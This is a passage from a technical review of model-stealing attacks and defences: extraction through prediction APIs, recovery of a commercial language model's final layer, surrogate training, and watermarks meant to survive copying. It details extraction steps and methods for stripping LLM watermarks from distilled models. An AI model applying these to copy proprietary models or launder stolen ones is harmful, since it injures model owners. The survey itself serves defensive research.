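Vendors have closed some of the side channels that software can reach. The table gives the main countermeasures and their state in 2026.

| Weakness | Countermeasure | State |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the processor's power use | Intel blurs the readings when SGX is on | In recent processor updates |
| Interrupting an enclave at every instruction | AEX-Notify, which disrupts precise interruption | In Intel's own toolkit, but missing from most others |
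| Hypervisor reads encrypted memory | TDX returns zeros; AMD's Ciphertext Hiding blocks access | TDX, and AMD processors from Zen 5 |
| Interposer reads encrypted memory | Encryption that varies each time | No fix for current server chips |
| Diverted connections | Formal verification of new internet standards | In progress in July 2026 |

AEX-Notify is the most direct defence against the timing attack, but it needs a newer processor instruction and a special handler inside the enclave. Park and colleagues found that Gramine, the layer on which earlier researchers ran Llama2 in SGX, didn't yet support AEX-Notify. Developers who write the handler themselves need expert knowledge of SGX. The usual software remedy, removing branches that depend on secrets, helps little because the attacker can recognise whole sequences of instructions.

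To defend against HyperTheft, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding tiny random amounts to a network's intermediate results before they reach memory, so that the ciphertexts seldom repeat. They expect little loss of accuracy because networks usually tolerate small disturbances, but they didn't measure it. A more general proposal to randomise what AMD's processors store would slow the processors considerably, and vendors haven't adopted it.

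Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so those chips will remain vulnerable to interposer attacks for as long as they are in use. Software can compensate by adding a changing counter to each piece of data before encryption. An Ars Technica passage, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post, describes a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory required, which is tolerable for a few signing keys but would increase 14 GB of model weights to 28 GB.

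A cheaper defence against forged attestations is for the key server to accept only a list of processors that the owner knows to be in a secure place, so that a key taken from any other processor is useless. The owner has to update the list as the cloud provider replaces machines, and has to trust whoever vouches for their location. Intel's published standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, lets operators sign such a statement, but its tools hadn't shipped when the forum post appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, sends people to check machines in person, which is slow.

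None of these location checks help an owner whose model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer is the person the owner needs to keep out.

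## Copying a model through its answers

Even a TEE with none of the weaknesses described in the previous section would let whoever controlled the machine send the model inputs and read its outputs, but nothing more. Any paying customer of an online service has the same access. An attack that needs only inputs and outputs therefore works as well against a model in a perfect enclave as against one behind an ordinary API, which is why Asokan considers hardware protection insufficient. A watermark doesn't block such an attack either, because the owner can look for the mark only once a copy exists, and the copying may already have removed it.

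This argument has three premises: the thief can query the model often enough, the answers contain enough information to build a useful surrogate, and building the surrogate costs less than developing a model independently. The first premise holds for most models that owners sell, but not for a fraud filter that processes only its owner's transactions. Whether the other two hold depends on the model, the thief's data and the form of the answers.

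Even if all three hold, an enclave still makes theft harder, because the thief has to pay for queries and usually gets an approximation instead of an exact copy.

### Four queries for four unknowns

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email is spam. With three input features, it computes

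z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + β and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The owner's secret is four numbers, w₁, w₂, w₃ and β. If the service returns the probability p, the thief can reverse the second formula to get z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the four unknowns, so four suitable queries are enough to find them.

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Probability returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
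| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2.0 | w₂ + β = −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₃ + β = −0.5 |

The first equation gives β, and subtracting it from the others gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and w₃ = 0.5. The thief can then compute the model's answer to any other input without the service. For the input (1, 1, 1), z is 0.5 and the probability is 0.622.

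Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, however much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues copied yes-or-no models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied a handwritten-digit recognition model hosted on Amazon's service, using 650 queries that cost about seven cents. They had trained the target models in their own accounts.

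A small neural network's answers also give the thief equations, but these are not linear, so the thief has to gradually adjust estimates of the weights to approach a solution. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown weights. With 1,112 queries, the surrogate agreed with the source on 98.2% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries it agreed on 99.96%.

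A surrogate can also reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct training data. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face from a face-recognition model, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the source model again.

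### Training a surrogate on unrelated pictures

A large image classifier has millions of weights, so thieves usually train a surrogate instead of solving equations. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that they can do this without knowing the source model's architecture, its training data or even what its labels mean. The attack has three steps:

1. Download a public network that someone has already trained on general photographs.
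2. Send the source model a large number of pictures and record the probabilities it returns.
3. Train the public network to give the same probabilities for the same pictures.

The table shows results for 60,000 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. The second column gives the share of the source model's classes that are also ImageNet classes.

| Task of the source model | Classes also in ImageNet | Source accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
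|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The bird result is the most striking, because the surrogate's training images included almost none of the species it learned to classify. The source model still assigns a probability to every species when given a picture of something else, and these probabilities show how it responds to shapes, colours and textures. The public network can already detect such features, so it mainly has to learn how the source model turns them into labels. The eye-disease result is weaker than it looks, since random guessing among five grades would be right 20% of the time.

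Orekondy and colleagues also spent 30 dollars on queries to copy a commercial service that describes faces. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. They had no independent answers to test the copies against, so they used the service's own answers after screening them by hand.

A thief can save queries by choosing carefully which pictures to send. When the thief's collection included the owner's training pictures among 2.2 million others, favouring the kinds of picture that the source model labelled confidently made the copy as accurate on birds after 10,000 queries as random choice did after 60,000. This helped much less when the collection was unrelated to the task.

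Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a benchmark. It is one of the two extraction attacks used in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

### More data, fewer queries

An attacker who already has many relevant pictures needs far fewer answers from the model. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which trains a model on a few labelled pictures and on the model's own guesses about many unlabelled ones. They gave the attacker the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels. With 250 queries, the surrogate reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training on the same number of answers. With 4,000 queries, it reached 93.3%, compared with 95.75% for the source model.

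In *No Privacy Left Outside*, by comparison, the surrogate of a fully shielded VGG16 reached only 14.62% on the same dataset with fewer than 500 queries. The networks differed, but much of the gap must come from differences in the attackers' data and training methods.

A thief who has 250 pictures of cars and frogs could label them by hand in about an hour, so the source model's answers saved little work. They would save more work with eye scans, which only specialists can grade.

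Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label 97.2% of the time. A surrogate trained on its answers for all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures reached 94.3%, while the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.7%. The attacker therefore gained 0.6 points by using the classifier's answers but remained 2.9 points behind it, so most of the advantage from the billion pictures did not carry over.

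### No data, many queries

*Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service* (Truong, 2021) describes an attack, developed jointly with Pratyush Maini, for a thief who has no suitable pictures. A second network, the generator, produces artificial images. The surrogate learns to match the source model's answers to these images, while the generator learns to produce images for which the two models give different answers. Each round therefore concentrates on what the surrogate has not yet learned.

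The generator improves an image using information about how small changes to it would affect the source model's answer. An attacker with white-box access could calculate this directly, but one with black-box access has to change the image slightly and query the model again, which takes many queries. The surrogate reached 99% of the source model's accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after two million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that data-free attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

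Truong also measured how the choice of query pictures affects the surrogate's accuracy. The source model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with pictures from the closely related CIFAR-100 gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. Knockoff Nets succeeded with unrelated pictures because it used ImageNet, which is very varied, whereas pictures of digits all look much alike.

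The next table gives the estimated cost of the queries at $1 to $2 per thousand, the price Orekondy and colleagues reported in 2019 for commercial image recognition.

| Attack | What the thief already has | Queries | Surrogate accuracy as a share of the source's | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10 | The training pictures, unlabelled | 4,000 | 97% | $4–8 |
| Knockoff Nets, birds | Unrelated photographs | 60,000 | 89% | $60–120 |
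| Data-free, SVHN | No pictures | 2 million | 99% | $2,000–4,000 |
| Data-free, CIFAR-10 | No pictures | 20 million | 92% | $20,000–40,000 |

A thief with 20,000 dollars could pay people to label far more than the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10's training set. The data-free attack therefore makes economic sense mainly when pictures are hard to get, or when queries are free because the model runs on the thief's own device.

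### Recovering the weights from the answers

Training rarely produces an exact copy. The 93.4% limit on fidelity from the first section comes from an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on ordinary pictures of clothing. Their trained models agreed with one another on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random images. An attacker who wants a closer match has to recover the weights directly.

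Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Suppose one neuron contributes 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) to the output. Where it switches on, the slope of the output changes by 6 in the direction of x₁ and by −3 in the direction of x₂. The ratio of these changes, 2 to −1, is the ratio of the neuron's incoming weights. The attack proceeds as follows:

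1. Vary the input along a straight line and find the points where the output bends.
2. At each bend, measure the change in slope in every input direction, which gives one neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor.
3. Work out the sign of that factor. The other neurons add slopes of their own, so a single bend doesn't show on which side the neuron is active.
4. With the first layer known, solve linear equations for the second.

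The size of the common factor doesn't affect the network's answers. But the attack requires raw scores with 64-bit precision, which few services return, and it works only on networks with one hidden layer. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some networks resist any such attack. A network with 30 hidden neurons can give a nonzero answer on so few possible inputs that finding one takes around 256¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) queries. They built these networks for the proof, and an ordinary trained network is unlikely to behave this way.

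*Navigating the Deep* (2025) traces how researchers extended the method to deeper networks. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered each layer in two stages, first the sizes of the weights and then their signs. Later researchers found faster ways to determine the signs, which let them extract much larger networks.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Deployed language models are far too large for these methods, but an attacker can still copy part of one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial models through their APIs. This layer multiplies a list of h internal values by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while h is typically a few thousand or less.

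The scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways. In a toy model with one internal value and three tokens, the table might be (2, −1, 3). One prompt could give the scores (4, −2, 6) and another (1, −0.5, 1.5), and every list would be a multiple of (2, −1, 3). A thief who compares the lists learns that h is 1 and recovers the table up to a constant factor. With a real model, the thief collects more than h lists of scores, counts how many are independent, and recovers the table up to an unknown mixing of its h columns. The stored noise masks in partitioned inference failed for a similar reason, because they also covered only a few dimensions.

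The APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list by raising the scores of different tokens in turn. They recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under 20 dollars and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

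This attack reveals a design detail and a small part of the weights, but it doesn't give the thief a working product, because the final layer can't produce text without the layers before it. To get one, the thief has to train a surrogate on the target model's replies. Asokan cites Krishna and colleagues, who copied BERT-based models by sending them random sequences of words, and Wallace and colleagues, who copied commercial translation systems. A later section covers the large campaigns against chatbots.

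### When extraction fails

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) examined whether the Knockoff Nets attack was a real threat. They repeated it against five models using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and the surrogates reached 75% to 97% of the source models' accuracy. They then tested the attack under different conditions.

In the original tests, the source model and the surrogate both started from the same kind of public network. Atli and colleagues also attacked two smaller networks that they had trained from scratch. The surrogate of a road-sign classifier with 91.5% accuracy reached 54.5%, compared with 94.8% when the source model started from a public network. The surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.5% accuracy reached 61.4%. Starting the surrogate from a different public network made little difference. Models trained from scratch may therefore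 be harder to copy, though these two were also less accurate.

The attack can fail if the attacker chooses unsuitable pictures. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four models with eye scans, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet pictures, the CIFAR-10 surrogate was poor at recognizing horses and deer, because the source model had labeled few of the pictures as either animal.

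But a real thief usually knows what a service does and can collect suitable pictures. Atli and colleagues list public datasets, search engines and data vendors as sources, and conclude that a realistic attacker can extract complex models. Their negative results apply mainly to owners whose data is rare, such as a hospital with scans that outsiders can't obtain.

Keeping the architecture secret offers less protection. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, attackers can often copy a model without knowing its architecture, although knowing it makes the copy more faithful. Attackers therefore have a reason to use side channels, such as the instruction timings described in the previous section, to learn the architecture.

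### Giving customers less information

The simplest defence is to return less detailed answers. In the logistic example, rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would give the thief weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51, which are almost correct. Rounding to one decimal place would give 1.69, −1.35 and 0.44. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern for models with several classes. Rounding to four or five places had no effect, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only labels. Rounding to three or four places did protect some decision trees, because the researchers' attack on trees used the exact probability to distinguish branches.

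If the service returns only a yes or no, the four queries in the example give "no, yes, no, no", which many different models would also give. The thief must then search for points where the answer changes. Along the line (x₁, 0, 0) it changes at x₁ = 0.5, which shows that β is −w₁/2. With enough such points, the thief can work out all the ratios between the weights, which suffice to reproduce the labels. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before, but at 50 cents per thousand these still cost only about a dollar. For small neural networks, they needed an average of 108,200 queries to reach 99.2% agreement using labels alone, and they doubted that a thief would save money at that price.

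For large image classifiers, the loss depends heavily on the task. The table shows the results that Atli and colleagues obtained.

| Task | Classes | Source | Surrogate from full probabilities | Surrogate from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Road signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
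| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the large losses on objects and birds to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are 200 alternatives. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this explanation well, because the surrogate there lost more than 17 points with only ten classes. The results also vary a good deal between tests. With full probabilities, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 71.1% in this test but 88.2% in the main test.

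Orekondy and colleagues found a smaller effect on the 256 kinds of object. With labels only, the attack kept 76% to 84% of its original performance. It kept 91% with the two highest probabilities, 96% with the top five, and 99% with all the probabilities rounded to two decimals. Jagielski and colleagues likewise saw almost no difference when the Instagram classifier returned only its top five. So an owner who wants real protection has to withhold probabilities altogether, but many honest customers need them. A clinic, for example, would treat a diagnosis with 51% confidence differently from one with 99%.

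Owners can also add noise to the model's answers or deliberately return some wrong ones. According to Atli and colleagues, this may lengthen the thief's training but doesn't stop Knockoff Nets. They add that wrong answers may be unacceptable in some services, such as malware detection, where a single one could let an attack through.

### Spotting and limiting queries

An owner could instead try to recognise a thief's queries. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to distinguish pictures that belong to the source model's task from others. For road signs and eye scans, it caught 99% of the thief's pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. For birds, the figures were 93% and 7%. The filter was nearly useless for the 256 kinds of object, at 63% and 44%, because ImageNet contains many of the same things. It checks each picture separately, so a thief can't evade it by spreading queries over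 many accounts.

Even a 7% error rate is high for a business, since a service that receives a million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 70,000 of them. The true rate could be higher, because the test used the dataset's own pictures as honest queries, and real customers also send blurred or irrelevant ones. If a thief sends pictures of birds to a bird classifier, the queries look just like a customer's, and Atli and colleagues argue that no filter of this kind can then tell them apart better than chance.

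A provider can limit each customer's queries without having to recognise the thief, but a thief can get around the limit by opening many accounts. Atli and colleagues consider making every customer pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make extra accounts expensive but would also exclude customers who can't afford that many. They conclude that identity checks and rate limits slow extraction but don't prevent it.

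When the model runs in a TEE on the customer's own device, queries carry no charge, but the hardware limits their speed. At the SGX speeds given earlier, 1.55 to 7.67 inferences per second, the data-free attack's 20 million queries would take one to five months, but Knockoff Nets' 60,000 queries would take only 2 to 11 hours. An owner can have the device cap the number of queries, as Kiri and colleagues propose. But stopping a thief who already has relevant pictures might require a cap as low as a few hundred queries, which an honest customer could use up in a day.

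## Watermarks designed to survive copying

Most of the watermarks described so far don't survive extraction. A watermark that does survive lets the owner recognise a surrogate, but the owner has to find the surrogate and test it first, and the watermark doesn't stop anyone from making one.

### Why ordinary triggers disappear

A thief who wants to copy a classifier of cars and birds sends it pictures of cars and birds. The owner's secret abstract images are not among them, so the surrogate never learns the pre-arranged answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, it also answers 1 when x₂ is −1, which never happens in normal use. The network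 computes

z = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

where R replaces negative numbers with zero, and answers 1 if z is positive. For ordinary inputs, z simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives the right answers. When x₂ is −1, z equals x₁, so the network answers 1 and the owner finds the mark.

The thief sends only ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same design on the answers. The surrogate computes

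z = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

This is almost the same rule for ordinary inputs. But when x₂ is −1, z is at most −0.04, so the surrogate outputs 0 and does not carry the watermark.

Larger networks behave similarly. Jia and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, using a small white square as the trigger, and found that triggers and ordinary digits activated largely different neurons. Across six combinations of data and network, surrogates kept only 0.3% to 9% of this kind of watermark.

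### DAWN: wrong answers to the thief's own queries

If the thief won't query the triggers, the owner can turn some of the thief's queries into triggers. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, do this with software that sits between the source model and its customers:

1. It computes a keyed hash of each query, a 256-bit number that looks random to anyone without the secret key.
2. If the first half of the hash is below r × 2¹²⁸, the query becomes a trigger. The owner chooses r, the share of queries that get a wrong answer.
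3. For a trigger, the second half of the hash determines how to shuffle the highest class probabilities, which puts a wrong label on top.
4. The owner records the trigger and its wrong answer under the customer's name.

A thief who trains a surrogate model on the replies also copies the watermark into it. Because customers send different queries, the owner can also tell from the triggers whose queries the thief used. Splitting the queries among several accounts doesn't change the replies, because they depend only on the picture and the key.

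Szyller and colleagues chose r, the fraction of queries answered wrongly on purpose, for a service with a million customers. They assumed that innocent models match triggers at random, and wanted a false-alarm probability below 2⁻⁶⁴ even if the owner tested every customer's watermark. If half of the triggers have to match, this takes 109 triggers for a model with ten classes and 27 for one with 256. The resulting values of r ranged from 0.027% to 0.43%. An honest customer who sent 100,000 pictures to one of the ten-class models would get about 109 deliberately wrong answers, and resending those pictures would return the same wrong answers.

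In the original tests, surrogates reproduced 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. Szyller and colleagues exclude thieves who keep the surrogate for private use. They acknowledge that a thief with plenty of data can remove the mark by fine-tuning the surrogate or extracting a second surrogate from it.

The averaging attack of Lukas and colleagues, described earlier, dilutes the wrong answers before training. DAWN's design includes a countermeasure that gives nearly identical pictures the same hash, but Szyller and colleagues left it out of their extraction tests. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the countermeasure treated over 85% of triggers consistently after small changes, but cropping or flipping changes a picture much more than that.

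In *Neural Honeytrace* (2025, revised January 2026), Xu, Fang and colleagues tested the averaging attack again. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of wrong answers that the surrogate reproduced from 49% to 6%, while accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 85.1%. The share probably started near 50% because they assumed that only half of all queries came from the thief. On a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy fell further, by 5.5 points, but the surrogate reproduced just 0.24% of the wrong answers. Xu and colleagues calculate that proving ownership at that rate, with one false alarm in 10,000, would take 6.7 million trigger queries, but DAWN plants at most about a hundred triggers in a thief's data at the rates Szyller and colleagues chose.

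### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues leave the model's answers unaltered and change its training instead. They make the network use the same neurons for triggers and ordinary pictures, so that a thief who copies its handling of ordinary pictures also copies its response to the triggers. For example, the owner might put a white square on pictures of the digit 1 and label them 7. Training then has to make the network's activations for these pictures resemble its activations for real 7s.

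The method uses a measure of how far two groups overlap. For one item i, it is

Sᵢ = −log(Σ e^(−d²/T) over i's own group ÷ Σ e^(−d²/T) over both groups)

d is the distance between the activations of i and another item, and T determines how quickly an item's influence falls with distance. Suppose T is 1 and a trigger has two neighbours: another trigger at a squared distance of 1 and a real 7 at a squared distance of 4. S is then 0.05, and it rises to 0.69 if the real 7 moves to a squared distance of 1. Training minimises the usual error minus κ times the average of S, summed over the layers, which pulls the groups together. A larger κ strengthens the watermark but lowers accuracy.

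The table shows the original results. Each mark figure is the share of triggers that surrogates answered as the owner intended, minus the same share for unmarked models.

| Data | Accuracy lost by the source model | Ordinary mark kept | Entangled mark kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 66% |
| Clothing | 0.2 points | 9% | 58% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 3.3 points | 6% | 25% |
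| Spoken words | 0.6 points | 4% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 points | 8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 points | 8% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, even the source model showed only 26% of the mark, so the embedding was weak before any copying. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries would be enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, but that confidence level still allows one false alarm in 20.

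Later measurements on CIFAR-10 vary widely. Xu and colleagues found that surrogates kept 40% of the entangled mark, while *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found over 99%. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2024) measured 51% when the source model returned probabilities and 36% when it returned only labels. The figure fell below 2% when the thief trained on the true labels as well as the source model's answers. An owner therefore can't expect a survival rate from one paper to hold for another network or another thief.

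Thieves who expect an entangled watermark are even more successful at removing it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, averaging reduced the watermark from 40% to 2% and accuracy from 88.7% to 87.5%.

Xiao and colleagues attack the mark after the model has been stolen. An entangled trigger is an ordinary picture with a pattern added and a different label, so the model has to separate the two versions. The thief takes some ordinary pictures, alters them strongly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and gives them random labels. Fine-tuning on these and on unaltered pictures disrupts the model's answers in the regions where triggers probably lie. The thief also pushes the last layer's weights away from their old values. In a test on the marked source model itself, as if the thief had stolen the file, the attack used 5% of the CIFAR-10 data and cut the trigger match from 99.9%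 to 8.8% and accuracy from 92.0% to 91.4%. Unmarked models matched 17.5% of the triggers, so by this measure the cleaned model looked less like a copy than an unmarked model did.

### Two replacements

Xiao and colleagues propose a watermark without such pairs of pictures. The owner collects a few hundred pictures from many classes unrelated to the task and gives them all the same label. Extra terms in the training loss make the activations for these pictures similar to one another and to those for ordinary pictures. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how many of the pictures it assigns to that label or to a second label, to which the group tends to move under attack. The owner should fix the second label before the test, because choosing whichever label turns out to be common would also make models that were not copied match more often.

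After extraction and the removal attack, surrogates matched 65% to 89% of the triggers, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. The lowest result is below the 70% given in the paper's abstract. The watermark lowered the source model's accuracy by less than 0.4 points on four tasks and by 2.7 points on the fifth. Xiao and colleagues designed the removal attack for the older kind of trigger, so the match rates don't show how well the new scheme would resist a thief who knows its design.

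Xu and colleagues add their mark to the answers, as DAWN does, but vary its strength from query to query. As a query's activations get closer to those of the secret triggers, the service shifts its reply further towards a target label and returns that label outright more often. The replies to a thief's ordinary queries then contain a trend that leads to the triggers. Across ten attacks, the surrogate kept at least 37% of the mark on CIFAR-10 and 26% on birds. In the worst case on birds, the owner would need about 590 queries to prove ownership.

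Honest customers of the bird classifier got 80.1% accuracy, about two points less than with the competing schemes. The drop was much larger for the thief's surrogate, which reached 43% in the basic attack, compared with about 74% under the other schemes. The method therefore also makes theft less rewarding.

### Triggers that copies already share

Pautov and colleagues leave the source model unchanged and search for pictures that its copies are likely to classify the same way it does. They blend two pictures of different classes and keep the blend if the source model assigns it to a third class. They then make 64 variants of the source model by adding random noise to its weights, and discard the blend unless every variant also assigns it to that third class. The search doesn't affect honest users, and the result is a fingerprint in Boenisch's sense.

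On CIFAR-10, surrogates matched 74% to 85% of 100 such triggers. They matched about as many when the thief used a different architecture or queried the model with pictures of house numbers. But independent models trained on CIFAR-10 matched 53% to 58%, while those trained on house numbers matched only 13% to 14%. The trigger labels are plausible for the blended pictures, so models with the same training data often agree on them. A threshold of 28 matches, which the guessing formula gave earlier for one false alarm in a million, would wrongly flag all of the independent CIFAR-10 models as stolen.

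The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only models whose weights lie within a distance of 40 from the source model's, while the measured surrogates were 45 to 82 away. With the settings used, the proven lower bound on the probability that the guarantee holds is also only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Pautov and colleagues suggest also rejecting triggers on which unrelated models agree with the source model. That would help an honest owner, but a dishonest one could keep those triggers, as in the false claims described earlier.

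In *Seeds Don't Lie* (2022), Shams, Nassi and colleagues looked for errors that only one model makes. They trained 20 CIFAR-10 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. For 10% of the test pictures, exactly one of the 20 models was wrong. Surrogates inherited that model's wrong answer on 1.57% of the test pictures, or 157 in total and about eight per model. Because this left so few pictures per model, they altered misclassified pictures to make the models more confident in their wrong answers, then chose the pictures that best separated surrogates from independent models.

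### A mark in generated text

The owner of a language model can mark every reply, since a sentence usually leaves some choice of words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, mainly used a method that works as follows:

1. Before each new token, the software combines the previous two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a quarter of the vocabulary at random. These are the "green" tokens.
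2. It raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.
3. To check a text, the owner recreates the green lists with the key and counts the green tokens.

In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 50 should be green. The probability of 90 or more is below one in a billion.

The method was designed to identify AI-written text, but a surrogate trained on marked replies also picks up some of the preference for green tokens. Sander and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with Llama-2-chat 7B and used them to fine-tune Llama-1 7B, varying the share of marked text. Each p-value in the table is the probability that a model without marked training data would score at least as high.

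| Owner's access to the suspect model | Owner has a record of the thief's queries | Share of marked data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Replies only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

An owner who has the suspect model's weights can feed it marked text and check whether the next token it predicts is green. Without the weights, the owner has to test the model's replies to about 10,000 queries. Both tests must ignore repeated word sequences and any that the model could have copied from the marked prompt. When Sander and colleagues skipped these precautions in the test that used only replies, models that had not been trained on marked text got p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

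The marked text was about as useful for training as unmarked text. Further fine-tuning on human writing weakened the trace but didn't erase it. When 10% of the original data carried the mark, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Removing the inherited mark

A thief can take extra steps to remove the trace. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained Llama models on 200,000 marked replies from GLM-4-9b-chat and tested three ways to do this. The first has another model paraphrase the replies before training. The second also steers the paraphrases away from the green tokens. The third trains on the marked replies, then counteracts the surrogate's preference for green tokens when it generates text.

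Both targeted remedies require the thief to estimate the green lists. To do so, the thief compares the surrogate's predictions before and after training, averaged over many passages that end in the same word. What the surrogate learned about the subject varies between passages and largely cancels out, but the preference for green tokens remains because it depends only on the last few words.

The table gives results for Llama-7B with green lists that depend on one preceding token. MT-Bench tests conversational ability and is scored out of 10. The model scored 2.64 before training. The preparation times are averages over all the settings tested.

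| Remedy | p-value from 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | none |
| Paraphrasing | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 32 hours |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37 hours |
| Counteracting the mark in use | 0.01 | 4.02 | 4 hours |

Pan and colleagues conclude that both targeted remedies eliminate the mark. That conclusion is convincing for targeted paraphrasing, though paraphrasing loses much of what the surrogate had learned. Counteracting the mark in use preserves the surrogate's ability, but the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.01 with 30,000, as it would if a weak trace remained. If the trend continued, the p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 100,000 tokens. The surrogate's weights also still contain the preference, so an owner who obtained them could test the model without the correction.

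The three remedies had similar effects on SynthID-Text, a different marking method that Google DeepMind uses in its Gemini chatbots. Surrogates inherited this mark less readily. When it depended on two preceding tokens, Pan and colleagues found no trace of it in a million tokens from the surrogate, even without a removal attack. The green-list mark also left no trace when it depended on three. An owner who wants surrogates to inherit the mark therefore has to use short sequences of preceding tokens, which are also the easiest for a thief to work out.

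A thief who trains a model on replies from several companies' models may not need a separate method to remove the watermarks. When half of the training data came from a second model with exactly opposite green lists, the p-value of the detection test rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but watermarks with randomly chosen keys also became harder to detect as Pan and colleagues added more source models, while the surrogate's ability stayed about the same.

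A clear trace of the watermark shows that marked text reached the training data, but not that the developer meant to copy the model. Sander and colleagues note that people hired to write training examples sometimes have a chatbot write them. The owner would have a stronger case with a record of one customer's queries, because they could test whether the suspect model was trained on the replies sent to that customer.

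## Distillation of commercial language models and how providers respond

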